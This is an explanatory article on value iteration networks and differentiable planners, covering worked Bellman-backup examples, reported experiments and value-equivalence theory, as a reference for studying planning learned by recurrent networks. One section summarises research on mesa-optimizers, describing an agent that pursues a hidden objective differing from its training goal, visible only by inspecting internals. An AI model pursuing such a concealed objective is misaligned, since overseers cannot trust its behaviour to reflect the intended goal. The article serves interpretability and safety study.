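# Value iteration networks and differentiable planners as reference points for planning learned by recurrent networks

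## Background: planning by spreading values across a grid

Value iteration is a classical algorithm for finding the best course of action in a problem whose rules are known in advance. It gives every situation a number and repeats one small calculation until the numbers stop changing. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the value iteration network (VIN), a neural network with an approximate form of this algorithm built into its layers. VINs are one kind of differentiable planner, a network whose planning computations are written as layers so that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, can train them.

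Because people chose the algorithm inside a VIN, they know roughly what it should compute, which nobody knows for most neural networks. This makes VINs a useful comparison for networks that have no built-in planning mechanism and were trained only to solve mazes or box-pushing puzzles, some of which still behave as if they look ahead.

### A maze as a decision problem

In a grid maze, an agent occupies one cell and at each step moves up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. Entering the goal cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns nothing. Sutton and Barto (2018) use such a maze, with 47 free cells, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook.

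Such a maze is a simple Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (here the cells), actions (the four moves), a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in each possible next state s′. In the maze these probabilities are all 0 or 1, because each move from a given cell always has the same result. If the floor were icy and the agent could slip, some would lie in between. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects the future. In a plain maze the agent's position is enough, but if the maze had a locked door, the state would also have to include whether the agent had picked up the key.

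In a maze, the value of a state is a more useful guide than rewards alone, because nearly all rewards are zero. A state's value is the total reward the agent can collect from that state onwards by acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts for 0.9 of its size, and one that arrives two steps later counts for 0.81. Every route that reaches the goal here earns the same reward of 1, so only discounting makes a short route better than a long one.

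The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s, even if a is not the best action, and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that has the correct Q-values for its current cell needs no further planning, because it can choose the action with the highest Q-value.

Values of neighbouring states depend on each other, and value iteration exploits this. Its basic step is the Bellman backup, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

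Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

new V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

For each action, the backup adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states the action may lead to. It then keeps the highest result. Value iteration repeats this backup over all the states, and each pass is called a sweep. The true values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which has the same form as the backup. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, presents value iteration as that equation turned into an update rule. With a finite number of states and a discount below 1, the estimates converge to the true values from any starting point. Reaching them exactly generally takes infinitely many sweeps, so programmers stop when a sweep changes the estimates very little.

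### The corridor

A simple example is a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D, with a goal after D. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the goal's value stays at 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at 0.

| After sweep | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

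In the first sweep only D's value changes, because only D has a move that earns a reward. Stepping right from D gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Cell C borders D, but its backup still uses D's old value of zero. In the second sweep C gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third sweep raises B to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the fourth raises A to 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, after which the values stop changing.

Value therefore spreads one cell per sweep. A cell d steps from the goal needs d sweeps to get its value, which is 0.9^(d − 1). In the third sweep, A's Q-values for left and right are both still zero, so an agent at A would have to guess. In the fourth, the Q-value for right is 0.729 and the Q-value for left is still zero.

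This description is correct only if every backup in a sweep uses the values from the previous sweep. Many programs instead overwrite the values in place, and one that visited D first, then C, B and A, would finish the whole corridor in a single sweep. The neural networks discussed below update all cells at once, so the one-cell-per-sweep rule applies to them.

The other assumption is that moves always succeed. Suppose instead that a move succeeds only eight times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent in place. D's value is then 0.8 after one sweep, 0.944 after two and about 0.970 after three, and it keeps approaching 0.976 without reaching it. The goal still first affects A's value in the fourth sweep, but that value is not yet correct.

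When moves are reliable and count equally, this spreading is equivalent to breadth-first search from the goal, which marks all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on. LaValle (2020), in *Wavefront propagation algorithms*, describes the version used in robot planning, where each ring of cells, or wavefront, is permanently assigned its distance to the goal. Value iteration reaches the same ring in the same round. Its values differ from the distances (0.81 instead of 3, for example), but either set can be converted into the other, and both lead an agent along the same shortest routes.

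Breadth-first search processes each cell once, while value iteration recomputes every cell in every sweep. In the corridor, value iteration performs sixteen backups over four sweeps, and only four of the backups change a value. In *Graph Search Methods*, another section of his textbook, LaValle notes that value iteration often uses most of its time on states that are already settled or that the wave from the goal has not reached. However, value iteration can handle unequal rewards and unreliable moves, which plain breadth-first search cannot.

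Quite different procedures can thus reach the same answer. LaValle notes in *Dijkstra Revisited* that one broad family of search algorithms finds optimal solutions to a finite problem regardless of the order in which it processes the states. A correct final map of distances or values is therefore weak evidence about the method that produced it, and the intermediate steps are more informative.

### Network layers that work on grids

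On a grid, the Bellman backup is local, since a cell's new value depends only on the cells next to it, and it follows the same rule everywhere. Convolution, the standard operation in image-processing networks, has both properties. It takes a grid of numbers and a small table of weights called a kernel, often three cells by three. At each cell, the network centres the kernel, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it, and writes the sum of the products into the same position of a new grid. A network usually has several such grids, called channels. For a maze, one input channel might mark the walls and another the goal.

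The kernel uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. This lets the network apply what it learns about a junction in one corner of the maze to a junction in the opposite corner. The number of weights also stays the same when the maze grows.

A recurrent network feeds its output back in as input and applies the same weights again. With a three-by-three kernel, each pass can carry information one cell further, so a goal fifteen cells away cannot influence a cell before the fifteenth pass. This limit comes from the kernel size, so it holds whatever the network computes. Such a network could imitate sweeps of value iteration, but nothing forces it to.

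Plain recurrence has a weakness: each pass overwrites the last, and information that matters later can easily get lost. The long short-term memory (LSTM) is a recurrent unit with a protected memory. At each pass it computes a candidate for new content and several gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The memory then becomes

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

and an output gate controls how much of the memory the rest of the network can see. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, the memory stays as it was. With the settings reversed, the candidate replaces it. The unit computes its gates from its current input and its previous output, using learned weights, so training determines what it keeps and for how long. A Bellman backup has no such option. It recomputes the value of every cell from the neighbours each time, and takes a maximum where the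 LSTM takes a blend.

A ConvLSTM combines convolution with the gated memory of an LSTM. Each grid cell has its own memory with several channels, and convolutions over the cell's neighbourhood compute the gates and candidate values. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built agents from stacks of these layers and deliberately left out any structure borrowed from a planning algorithm.

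### An early attempt at learning the maze computation

The idea of training a grid of identical cells to solve mazes is older than the VIN, and Tamar and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work. In *Beyond Feedforward Models Trained by Backpropagation*, Ilin, Kozma and Werbos (2007) used a cellular recurrent network, which has a small neural network for each maze cell. These networks all share the same weights, and each is connected to its four neighbours. Each cell received one input for whether it was clear or blocked and another for the goal. After twenty internal steps, its output was meant to equal the length of the shortest path from that cell to the goal. This is the same calculation as in the corridor example, but with costs in place of rewards, so the backup takes the smallest neighbouring value and adds 1.

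Donald Wunsch had shown in 2000 that such a network could solve the problem with suitable weights set by hand. The difficulty was finding suitable weights by training. Ilin and colleagues trained the network on thirty mazes of five cells by five, with correct distances from a conventional dynamic programming algorithm as targets, and tested it on ten mazes it had not seen. They counted how often the output pointed to the right next move. Ordinary backpropagation, the usual way of computing how each weight contributes to the error, stayed near the chance level of 50 percent even after 500 training cycles. The extended Kalman filter, a method adapted from signal processing, reached 75 to 80 percent after 150 cycles.

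That was an advance in training, but the networks were not yet reliable planners. If errors were independent, a network would get every move of a five-move route right less than a third of the time. The networks were designed to settle into a steady state before their answer was read, as value iteration does once its values are correct. During training some networks stopped settling but still did well on new mazes, an early sign that training need not reproduce the textbook procedure.

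### What a network learns from

Ilin and colleagues trained their network on the correct number for every cell. Researchers who train agents usually provide less information. In imitation learning, an expert provides example situations with the right action for each, and the network learns to reproduce those actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns without an expert by acting, observing the rewards that follow, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward.

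Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. The model predicts the next state and reward, and the policy is a rule for choosing actions. Model-based reinforcement learning methods plan in this sense, while model-free methods learn from trial and error alone. In a maze example from their textbook, a model-free agent needed about 25 episodes to approach the best route. An agent that also learned a model, and used it for fifty imagined moves after each real one, needed about three. Knowledge of the goal also spread backwards cell by cell in the model-free agent, but it advanced by only one step per episode of real experience.

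A network trained with model-free methods may still plan when it runs, because "model-free" describes only the training. A VIN, for example, contains a planning module, yet Tamar and colleagues point out that model-free methods can train it like any other network. It is harder to settle whether a general-purpose network can learn to do something similar without the module, because good performance does not prove that it plans. Tamar and colleagues concede that a purely reactive network, one that maps what it sees to an action without any planning computation, could in principle learn the best response to every maze if the training data covered them all. Covering them all is often impractical, so success on unfamiliar mazes is some evidence of planning.

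### The same algorithm, or only the same behaviour?

A freely trained network that seems to plan may or may not be running the algorithm built into a designed planner. Guez and colleagues preferred to judge planning by behaviour, looking at whether an agent copes with new situations, learns from little data and improves when given extra time to compute. They argued that if a network had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, it would be odd to define planning in a way that excluded it.

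Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, take the opposite view for safety reasons. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Planning algorithms are optimizers. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and the phenomenon mesa-optimization. One of their examples is TreeQN, an agent whose designers built in a tree search. They suggest that a sufficiently flexible network might learn a similar algorithm by itself.

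"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that a mesa-optimizer may pursue an objective other than the one used in training. For example, an agent might be rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, an agent that seeks doors would behave identically to one that seeks red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent would navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Its behaviour during training would not have revealed this difference, so an investigator would have to examine its internals.

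How to look for the agent's objective depends on the algorithm its network uses. In value iteration, the objective is in the reward term R, and an investigator who found that term in the network could check whether it was high at doors or at red things. A network that finds its routes in some other way may have no separate reward term to inspect. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for them.

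## How a value iteration network computes a plan

A VIN takes in a picture of a map and the agent's position, and outputs a probability for each possible move. In between, it runs a fixed number of value iteration sweeps on an internal decision problem, a grid with one state for each cell of the map. Later papers, including *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), call this internal problem the latent MDP. Training sets its rewards and transitions, which need not match those of the real maze.

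### From a map to a reward image

In the grid experiments of Tamar and colleagues, the picture consists of two grids of numbers. One has a 1 at every obstacle and the other has a 1 at the goal, with 0 everywhere else. A small convolutional network, f_R, turns them into a single grid, the reward image:

R̄ = f_R(map)

A bar over a symbol marks a quantity in the latent MDP. The network f_R applies 150 three-by-three kernels, then one more kernel that combines their outputs into one number per cell, which gives the reward image. A sensible reward image would be high at the goal and low at obstacles, but the designers do not specify this. The examples used in imitation learning also contain no rewards.

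Neither grid shows where the agent is, so the reward image and the value map that the network computes from it are the same wherever the agent stands. One planning computation therefore works for every position on a map, and Tamar and colleagues used this to keep VINs from being much slower than networks without a planning module.

### One iteration

The network now needs a Q-value for every action in every cell. It has one channel per action, and a convolution fills each channel. Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, give the clearest form of the update, with separate weights for rewards and values:

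Q̄(a, s) = Σ [ W_R(a, s′ − s) · R̄(s′) + W_V(a, s′ − s) · V̄(s′) ], summed over the nine cells s′ in the three-by-three block centred on s

new V̄(s) = the largest Q̄(a, s) over all channels a

The expression s′ − s is an offset, such as "one cell to the right". The sum is a convolution because the weights depend only on the channel and the offset.

To see why this is a Bellman backup, suppose the agent collects a reward for the cell it arrives in. The Q-value is then the sum of P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + γ · V(s′)] over the possible next cells s′. Multiplying out the bracket gives the two sums in the VIN's convolution, one over rewards with weights P and one over values with weights γ · P.

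| In the VIN | In value iteration |
|---|---|
| Reward image R̄ | Reward for arriving in each cell |
| Reward weights W_R | Transition probabilities P |
| Value weights W_V | Transition probabilities times the discount, γ · P |
| One channel of Q̄ | Q-values of one action in all cells |
| Maximum over channels | Choice of the best action |
| One pass through the layer | One sweep over all states |

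*Value Propagation Networks* (2018) interprets the module the same way. In this interpretation, the reward depends on the starting and arrival cells, and the transition weights are the same everywhere on the grid.

Tamar and colleagues wrote the update more compactly by stacking the value map on the reward image as an extra channel and applying a single convolution to the stack. This notation led one conference reviewer of their paper to object that the network seemed to add up rewards instead of values. The network adds up both, because the stack includes the value map from the previous pass.

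The maximum also differs from the max-pooling common in image networks, which keeps the largest number among neighbouring positions within one channel. A VIN instead compares the channels at a single position to find the best action there.

The weights have the same role as transition probabilities, but they can be negative and, as Wang and colleagues point out, need not add up to one. There is also no separate discount factor, because any discounting is part of W_V. The textbook guarantee that the values converge therefore doesn't automatically apply. It would apply if the absolute values of the weights in each channel of W_V added up to less than one, since each pass would then shrink the gap between any two value maps. Ordinary training does not impose this condition.

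### Repeating the step and choosing a move

The value map starts at zero. After each pass, the network stacks the new map with the unchanged reward image and applies the same weights again. The designers choose the number of passes, K, in advance, so the network stops after K passes even if the values are still changing.

After the last pass the network discards almost everything it has computed. It keeps only the Q-values at the agent's own cell, one from each channel, and a final layer turns them into move probabilities:

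z(b) = Σ W_out(a, b) · Q̄(a, agent's cell), summed over the channels a

probability of move b = exp(z(b)) / Σ exp(z(c)), summed over all real moves c

The second formula, softmax, gives the highest score the highest probability and keeps all probabilities positive. Value iteration would take the action with the largest Q-value, but softmax is smooth, so the network can be trained by gradient descent.

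The final layer is necessary because the channels don't have to correspond to real moves. In the grid experiments, the agent could move in eight directions, while the VIN had ten channels. Tamar and colleagues found that using more channels than real actions improved learning. Someone examining a trained VIN therefore cannot assume that a particular channel stands for a particular move, such as "left".

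With two input maps, nine offsets and ten channels, the planning layer has only 180 weights, and the network reuses all of them in every pass. The whole VIN has a little over 4,000 weights, most of them in f_R.

### A detour around a wall

The following grid has two rows and three columns, and walls surround it. The agent can move up, down, left and right.

| Start | Wall | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | **Y** | **Z** |

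Suppose that the reward image has −10 at every wall cell, including the border, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The network has one channel for each move. In the channel for "right", W_R is 1 for the cell on the right and W_V is 0.9 for the same cell, with zeros at the other eight offsets. The channel therefore computes

Q̄(right, s) = R̄(cell to the right) + 0.9 · V̄(cell to the right)

and the other three channels do the same for their own directions. As in the corridor, the goal's value stays at 0.

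| Iteration | Value of Z | Value of Y | Value of X | Value of start | Start's Q-value for right | Start's Q-value for down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −9.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | −9.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | −9.1 | 0.729 |

The open cells are effectively the earlier corridor bent into a hook, so the same values appear in the same order and the start gets 0.729 in the fourth iteration. The goal is only two columns from the start, but the value reaches the start along the four-move route around the wall.

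The start's Q-value for "right" rises from −10 to −9.1 in the second iteration, although the agent can't go there. The network updates wall cells like any others, and the wall next to the goal gets a value of 1 because a move from it would reach the goal. Only the penalty keeps the agent from choosing to move into the wall. With a wall reward of −0.1, for example, moving right would be worth −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, more than the 0.729 of the detour. The detour is worth more only if the wall reward is below −0.171.

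A textbook model would not need this penalty because its transition function would specify that moving right from the start leaves the agent where it is. A VIN applies the same transition weights in every cell, so it cannot represent a move that works in one cell and fails in another. Wang and colleagues blame this limitation for many of the VIN's failures on long paths.

For the same reason, the weights cannot end the episode at one particular cell. If the goal's value were not held at 0, an agent could step off the goal and back on to collect the reward again. In this example, Z's value would then rise to 1.81 in the third iteration. The start's value would still be 0.729 in the fourth iteration, because the increase would not reach it until the sixth. The best route would remain the same.

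The example also shows how a VIN can learn that walls are bad from the expert's moves alone, without labels for good and bad cells. Suppose an untrained network scores "right" highest at the start, but the expert moved down. Gradient descent lowers the score for "right", which it can do by lowering the reward of the cell on the right. This changes the weights of f_R that respond to obstacles, and because the weights are shared, the change affects obstacles on every map. Gradient descent also raises the score for "down", which it can similarly do by raising the goal's reward. Once the detour has the highest value, a one-unit change in the goal's reward changes the score for "down" by 0.729, so some of the correction reaches f_R at the goal, four moves away.

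### Learning from shortest paths

Tamar and colleagues trained VINs by imitation on 5,000 grids with randomly placed obstacles. For each grid they computed seven shortest paths between random starts and goals, and the network learned to predict the next move at every step of these paths. They then placed each network on new grids and let it choose every move. A run succeeded if the agent reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

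*Value Iteration Networks* set K, the number of iterations, to 10 for 8×8 grids, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28, so that information about the goal could reach every cell. A diagonal move counts as one move, so no two cells on an open 28×28 grid are more than 27 moves apart, and 36 iterations left at least nine for detours.

"Value Iteration Networks" compares the planner with two reactive networks. One was a convolutional network (CNN) with five convolution layers, modelled on a well-known network for playing Atari games. The other was a fully convolutional network (FCN), a design from image segmentation, where the task is to label every pixel. The filters in its first layer were large enough to span the whole map, so information about the goal could reach every cell in one step. If this network failed, it could not be because that information had not reached some cells.

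| Grid | VIN success | CNN success | FCN success | VIN prediction loss | CNN prediction loss | FCN prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 28×28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Prediction loss is the share of single moves on which the network disagreed with the expert. On the largest grids, the three networks had similar losses. The FCN's loss was lower than the VIN's, but the VIN completed 97% of its runs and the FCN completed 76.6%.

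Part of the explanation is that a network can disagree with the expert without making a mistake, since a grid often has several shortest paths and the expert follows only one. If every disagreement made the run fail and disagreements occurred independently, a VIN with a loss of 0.11 would complete a fifteen-move route only about 17% of the time. Most of its disagreements must therefore have been harmless, while those of the reactive networks more often made the run fail. Tamar and colleagues suggest that the planning structure concentrates a VIN's errors on less important parts of the route, whereas reactive networks learn the easily predictable moves but fail at the whole task.

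The size of the VIN's advantage depends heavily on which network it is compared with. In an earlier draft of the paper, the best reactive network on 28×28 grids was a plain fully connected one, with a success rate of 22.1%. The two convolutional designs in the final version more than tripled that figure. A still stronger reactive network can even outperform the VIN. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (Nie, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared a VIN with ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on mazes generated by depth-first search. ResNet18 had a success rate of 91.8% on 28×28 mazes, compared with 81.0% for the VIN, but the VIN did better on 45×45 mazes, with 72.1% to ResNet18's 66.3%. A network can therefore achieve high success on unfamiliar mazes of moderate size without a planning module.

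The earlier draft also tested VINs on 36×36 grids with K set to 44, and 92.3% of runs succeeded. For large maps, Tamar and colleagues proposed a hierarchical VIN. It first runs value iteration on the map at half resolution, where each iteration covers twice the distance, and then feeds the resulting values to a second planner at full resolution. On 28×28 grids, it succeeded on 98.1% of runs with only 16 iterations, slightly more than the ordinary VIN did with 36. Sixteen iterations at full resolution would not have been enough to carry information from the goal to distant cells, so the network must have used the coarse plan.

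### Is depth enough?

A VIN with K = 20 applies twenty planning layers in a row, so it is much deeper than the reactive networks in these tests, and its advantage might come from this depth alone. Tamar and colleagues tested this on 16×16 grids by untying the weights. The untied network had the same sequence of convolutions and maximums but could learn different weights for each pass. In principle, it could do everything an ordinary VIN can by learning the same weights for every pass.

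| Share of training data | VIN success | Untied VIN success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

Untying the weights reduced success at every data size, most when data were scarce. The ordinary VIN did better with a fifth of the data than the untied one with all of it. An ordinary VIN learns one backup and uses it in every pass, so what it learns from a goal three moves away also applies to a goal fifteen moves away. The untied version must learn each pass separately, and its planning layers have about 3,600 weights instead of 180.

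Still, the untied network beat the CNN, which reached 87.6% on grids of this size with the full data. Repeating an identical step is a defining feature of value iteration, but these results suggest that much of a VIN's success comes from other parts of its design. The comparison doesn't show which ones, because the untied VIN and the CNN differ in several ways. For example, the CNN shrinks the map during processing, while the VIN keeps a separate value for every cell until the end.

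### Learning by trial and error

In a separate experiment, Tamar and colleagues trained VINs by reinforcement learning. They used trust region policy optimization, a standard model-free method that limits how much the agent's behaviour changes in each update. An untrained agent on a difficult map would almost never find the goal by chance, so they began with maps where the goal was one step away. They increased the distance by one step whenever the agent's average return passed a threshold.

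On new 8×8 maps, the VIN reached the goal in 90.9% of trials and a CNN in 86.9%. On 16×16 maps the figures were 82.5% and 33.1%, even though the CNN had twice as many training iterations. The gap on the larger maps is much wider than in the imitation experiment, where the CNN's success rate was 87.6%, but the CNNs and tasks differed between the two experiments, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The VIN's results still show that its planning module can learn useful weights from reward alone.

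### Photographs, moving particles and web pages

The obstacle grids gave the network a perfect map. Tamar and colleagues also tested whether a VIN could work from raw images, using overhead photographs of Mars in which slopes of 10 degrees or more counted as obstacles. The network received the photographs but not the elevation data, and was trained only on examples of shortest paths. It succeeded on 84.8% of test runs. For comparison, they used correct labels to train a separate network to recognise obstacles, then gave its output to an exact planner, which succeeded on 90.3%. The VIN came fairly close without obstacle labels, presumably because f_R learned to identify steep ground to predict the paths.

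In a continuous control test, the agent steered a particle with momentum around obstacles. The VIN planned on a coarse 16×16 grid and passed the values around the particle's position to another network, which chose the forces. On new maps, the particle's average final distance from the target was 0.35 with the VIN and 0.58 with a CNN. There were few training maps, so the designers initialized the transition weights to values suited to a grid. For example, the channel for moving north-west began with the discount factor in the top left corner of its kernel and zeros elsewhere. The VIN therefore had a correct model of movement before training but still had to learn the rewards.

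The web test replaced the grid with a network of pages. The agent was given four sentences from a target page and had to reach that page by following links, starting at most four clicks away. For the full Wikipedia, Tamar and colleagues ran value iteration on a much smaller site, Wikipedia for Schools, and added the result to the output of an existing reactive network. The combined network reached the target by the shortest route somewhat more often, with an average reward of 0.304 against 0.278. Its first choice of link was wrong 50.6% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the reactive network alone, but the correct link was missing from its top four choices slightly more often. The benefit was small compared with that in the grid experiments, perhaps because a plan made on a smaller site is only a rough guide to the full one.

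### What the learned maps look like

Success rates reveal little about what happens inside a VIN, and several reviewers of the paper by Tamar and colleagues asked for more analysis of it. One wanted to see the learned reward image. Another doubted that the network was planning and suggested it might be just another very deep convolutional network with many adjustable weights.

An appendix to the paper shows the reward image and value map for a sample grid. The reward image is strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The slight negative reward means each extra step lowers the total, which favours short routes much as discounting does. The value map slopes upwards towards the goal and bends around the obstacles, so an agent that always moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest value would go around them. Tamar and colleagues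 took this as a sign that the module had learned an effective planning computation.

The maps are informative because training could have produced something else. Nobody programmed the network to penalise obstacles or reward the goal, and the final layer could have used many other patterns. The network's design adds to the evidence, because in the grid experiments the final layer receives only the Q-values at the agent's cell. The reward image at any cell depends only on the five-by-five block of the map around it, since f_R has just two layers with three-by-three kernels. Information about a distant goal can therefore influence the agent's move only through the planning iterations.

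But the plots show only the end of the computation, so they do not show whether the values spread outwards from the goal one cell per iteration. They also do not compare the learned values with exact ones. Nie and colleagues later made this comparison on a maze and found that their trained VIN's reward image was messy and its value map had less sharp edges at obstacles than the exact map.

The reward image also doesn't reliably show the network's objective. Tamar and colleagues stress that it need not equal the true reward as long as it leads to the right moves. They describe it as a form of reward shaping, which changes the rewards so that a planner finds good actions sooner. A high value at a cell could mean that the cell is a goal, or only that it lies on the way to one. The plotted example happens to be easy to read because its single peak is at the goal.

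Another reviewer of the paper by Tamar and colleagues questioned the phrase "learns to plan". The sequence of convolutions and maximums is fixed before training, and the network learns a model for which that sequence gives useful results. The plots are therefore evidence about the quality of this model. A third reviewer proposed a more direct test, letting the agent act on the planned values alone, without the trained final layer, and measuring how often it reached the goal.

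## Where a trained VIN departs from exact value iteration

A VIN's architecture fixes its sequence of operations, but training determines the problem they solve. Tamar and colleagues assumed only that there is some latent MDP whose best plan contains useful information about the best moves in the real task. Training adjusts the network's MDP so that its moves match an expert's, in imitation learning, or earn more reward, in reinforcement learning, without comparing its internal values with the correct ones.

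Training can therefore arrive at many different rewards and values. For example, doubling every number in the reward image doubles all the values but leaves the best move in each cell the same. The weights can even describe moves that no agent could make. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, notes that a VIN has separate weights for rewards and values, and that the two sets can represent very different dynamics. One channel could take its reward from the cell on the right and its value from the cell above, whereas in a real MDP both come from the cell where the agent lands. Someone who reads a trained kernel as a table of transition probabilities may therefore find no consistent move in it.

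### Models that are right only about values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a theory of such models. A model here is a set of rewards and transition probabilities. For a policy π and any assignment v of numbers to states, the backup T_π is

T_π v(s) = the average of R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) over the actions a that π takes in s

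The Bellman backup for a policy uses the policy's own choice of action in place of the maximum over actions. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if this backup gives the same result under both models for every policy and function in those sets.

The four-cell corridor shows how wrong such a model can be. Its cells A, B, C and D have the values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Suppose a model predicts that moving right from B leaves the agent in B with probability 10/19 and takes it past C to D with probability 9/19. The expected value of the next cell is then (10 × 0.81 + 9 × 1) / 19 = 0.9. This equals the value of C, where the move actually leads, so planning with either this model or the true one gives B the same value and produces the same moves.

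The agreement holds only for those values. If value iteration starts from zero, the true model leaves B at 0 until the third sweep, while the wrong model gives B a value of 0.43 in the second because it lets the agent jump to D. The two models produce the same final map and differ only in the intermediate maps.

Adding more policies and functions to the sets rules out more wrong models. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model remains, or none if the network can't represent a perfect one. Determining the transitions completely takes as many independent functions as there are states and as many independent policies as there are actions. For a 28×28 grid with eight moves, that means 784 functions and eight policies. When they describe existing planners in this framework, they assign the VIN one value function and one policy, the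 one that is greedy for its current values. An imitation-trained VIN has to match even less, since its training data contain no values.

A model that ignores part of the world can still be the better choice. In experiments on small control tasks, Grimm and colleagues trained some limited-capacity models for value equivalence and others to predict the next state as accurately as possible. The models trained for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when capacity was tight.

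There is also a guarantee for models of this kind, but a VIN doesn't meet its conditions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers models that only have to give the correct long-run value of each policy. Many different models do this for every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also best in the real environment. The same guarantee holds if a model gives correct values for all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. If even one of these is left out, it may be the only optimal policy, and the model may undervalue it.

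A model trained for value equivalence can fail to achieve it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examined MuZero, an agent that plays board games and Atari games by planning with a learned model. The model's value predictions worsened rapidly as the prediction horizon grew, even for the agent's own policy, and they were poor for unfamiliar policies. MuZero plans quite differently from a VIN, but these results are a reason not to assume that a planner that acts well has an accurate model.

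### Walls that exist only as penalties

The first specific departure comes from the shared kernel, which forces the network to represent a wall as a place the agent can enter but shouldn't. The general design by Tamar and colleagues allowed transitions to depend on the map, but the transitions in their grid networks did not.

The wall penalty needed to make a detour worthwhile depends on the map. In the earlier example, where a wall separated the start from the goal, the reward for entering the wall had to be below −0.171 to make a four-move detour worthwhile. More generally, stepping into a wall cell beside the goal is worth the wall reward plus 0.9, and a detour of L moves is worth 0.9^(L − 1), so a ten-move detour requires a wall reward below −0.513. If the network uses a small negative reward per move instead of a discount, no fixed penalty is enough for every map. With a reward of −0.01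 per move and a wall penalty of 1, going through a wall gives a higher return whenever it saves more than 100 moves. *Value Propagation Networks* argues that a network trained on small maps only needs a penalty that outweighs the longest detour in training, which may be too small for larger maps.

Ishida tested the penalties by training a VIN on 4,000 mazes and checking, in every cell, whether all the legal moves scored higher than all the moves into walls. In 24.6% of cells, at least one move into a wall scored as high as a legal move, or higher. The agent would not necessarily hit a wall in those cells, because its top-scoring move could still be legal. But exact value iteration with correct transitions would not give a move into a wall the value of the cell behind it. The VIN's agents also often got stuck at cells that had a higher value than their surroundings but were not next to the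 goal. This cannot happen with exact values in a maze with one goal, because every cell away from the goal gets its value, discounted, from a higher-valued neighbour.

### A goal that does not end the episode

The shared kernel also prevents a VIN from ending the episode at the goal, so in the latent MDP the agent can step off the goal and return to collect the reward again. The table shows the same corridor, except that the goal G now follows D as an ordinary cell. Entering G still earns 1.

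| After sweep | A | B | C | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 1.629 | 1.81 | 1.629 |
| Limit | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 |

In the second sweep, G's value becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 because the agent could step back to D and re-enter G. In the third, D's value becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81. The agent can keep collecting 1 every second move, so D's value converges to the solution of V = 1 + 0.81 · V, which is 1 / 0.19, or about 5.26.

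The final values of A to D are all 5.26 times the correct ones, so the best move in each of these cells is still to the right. A VIN can therefore have an optimal policy even when its values are badly wrong. The error would show up in a comparison of value maps, and in values that keep rising long after the goal's value first reaches them.

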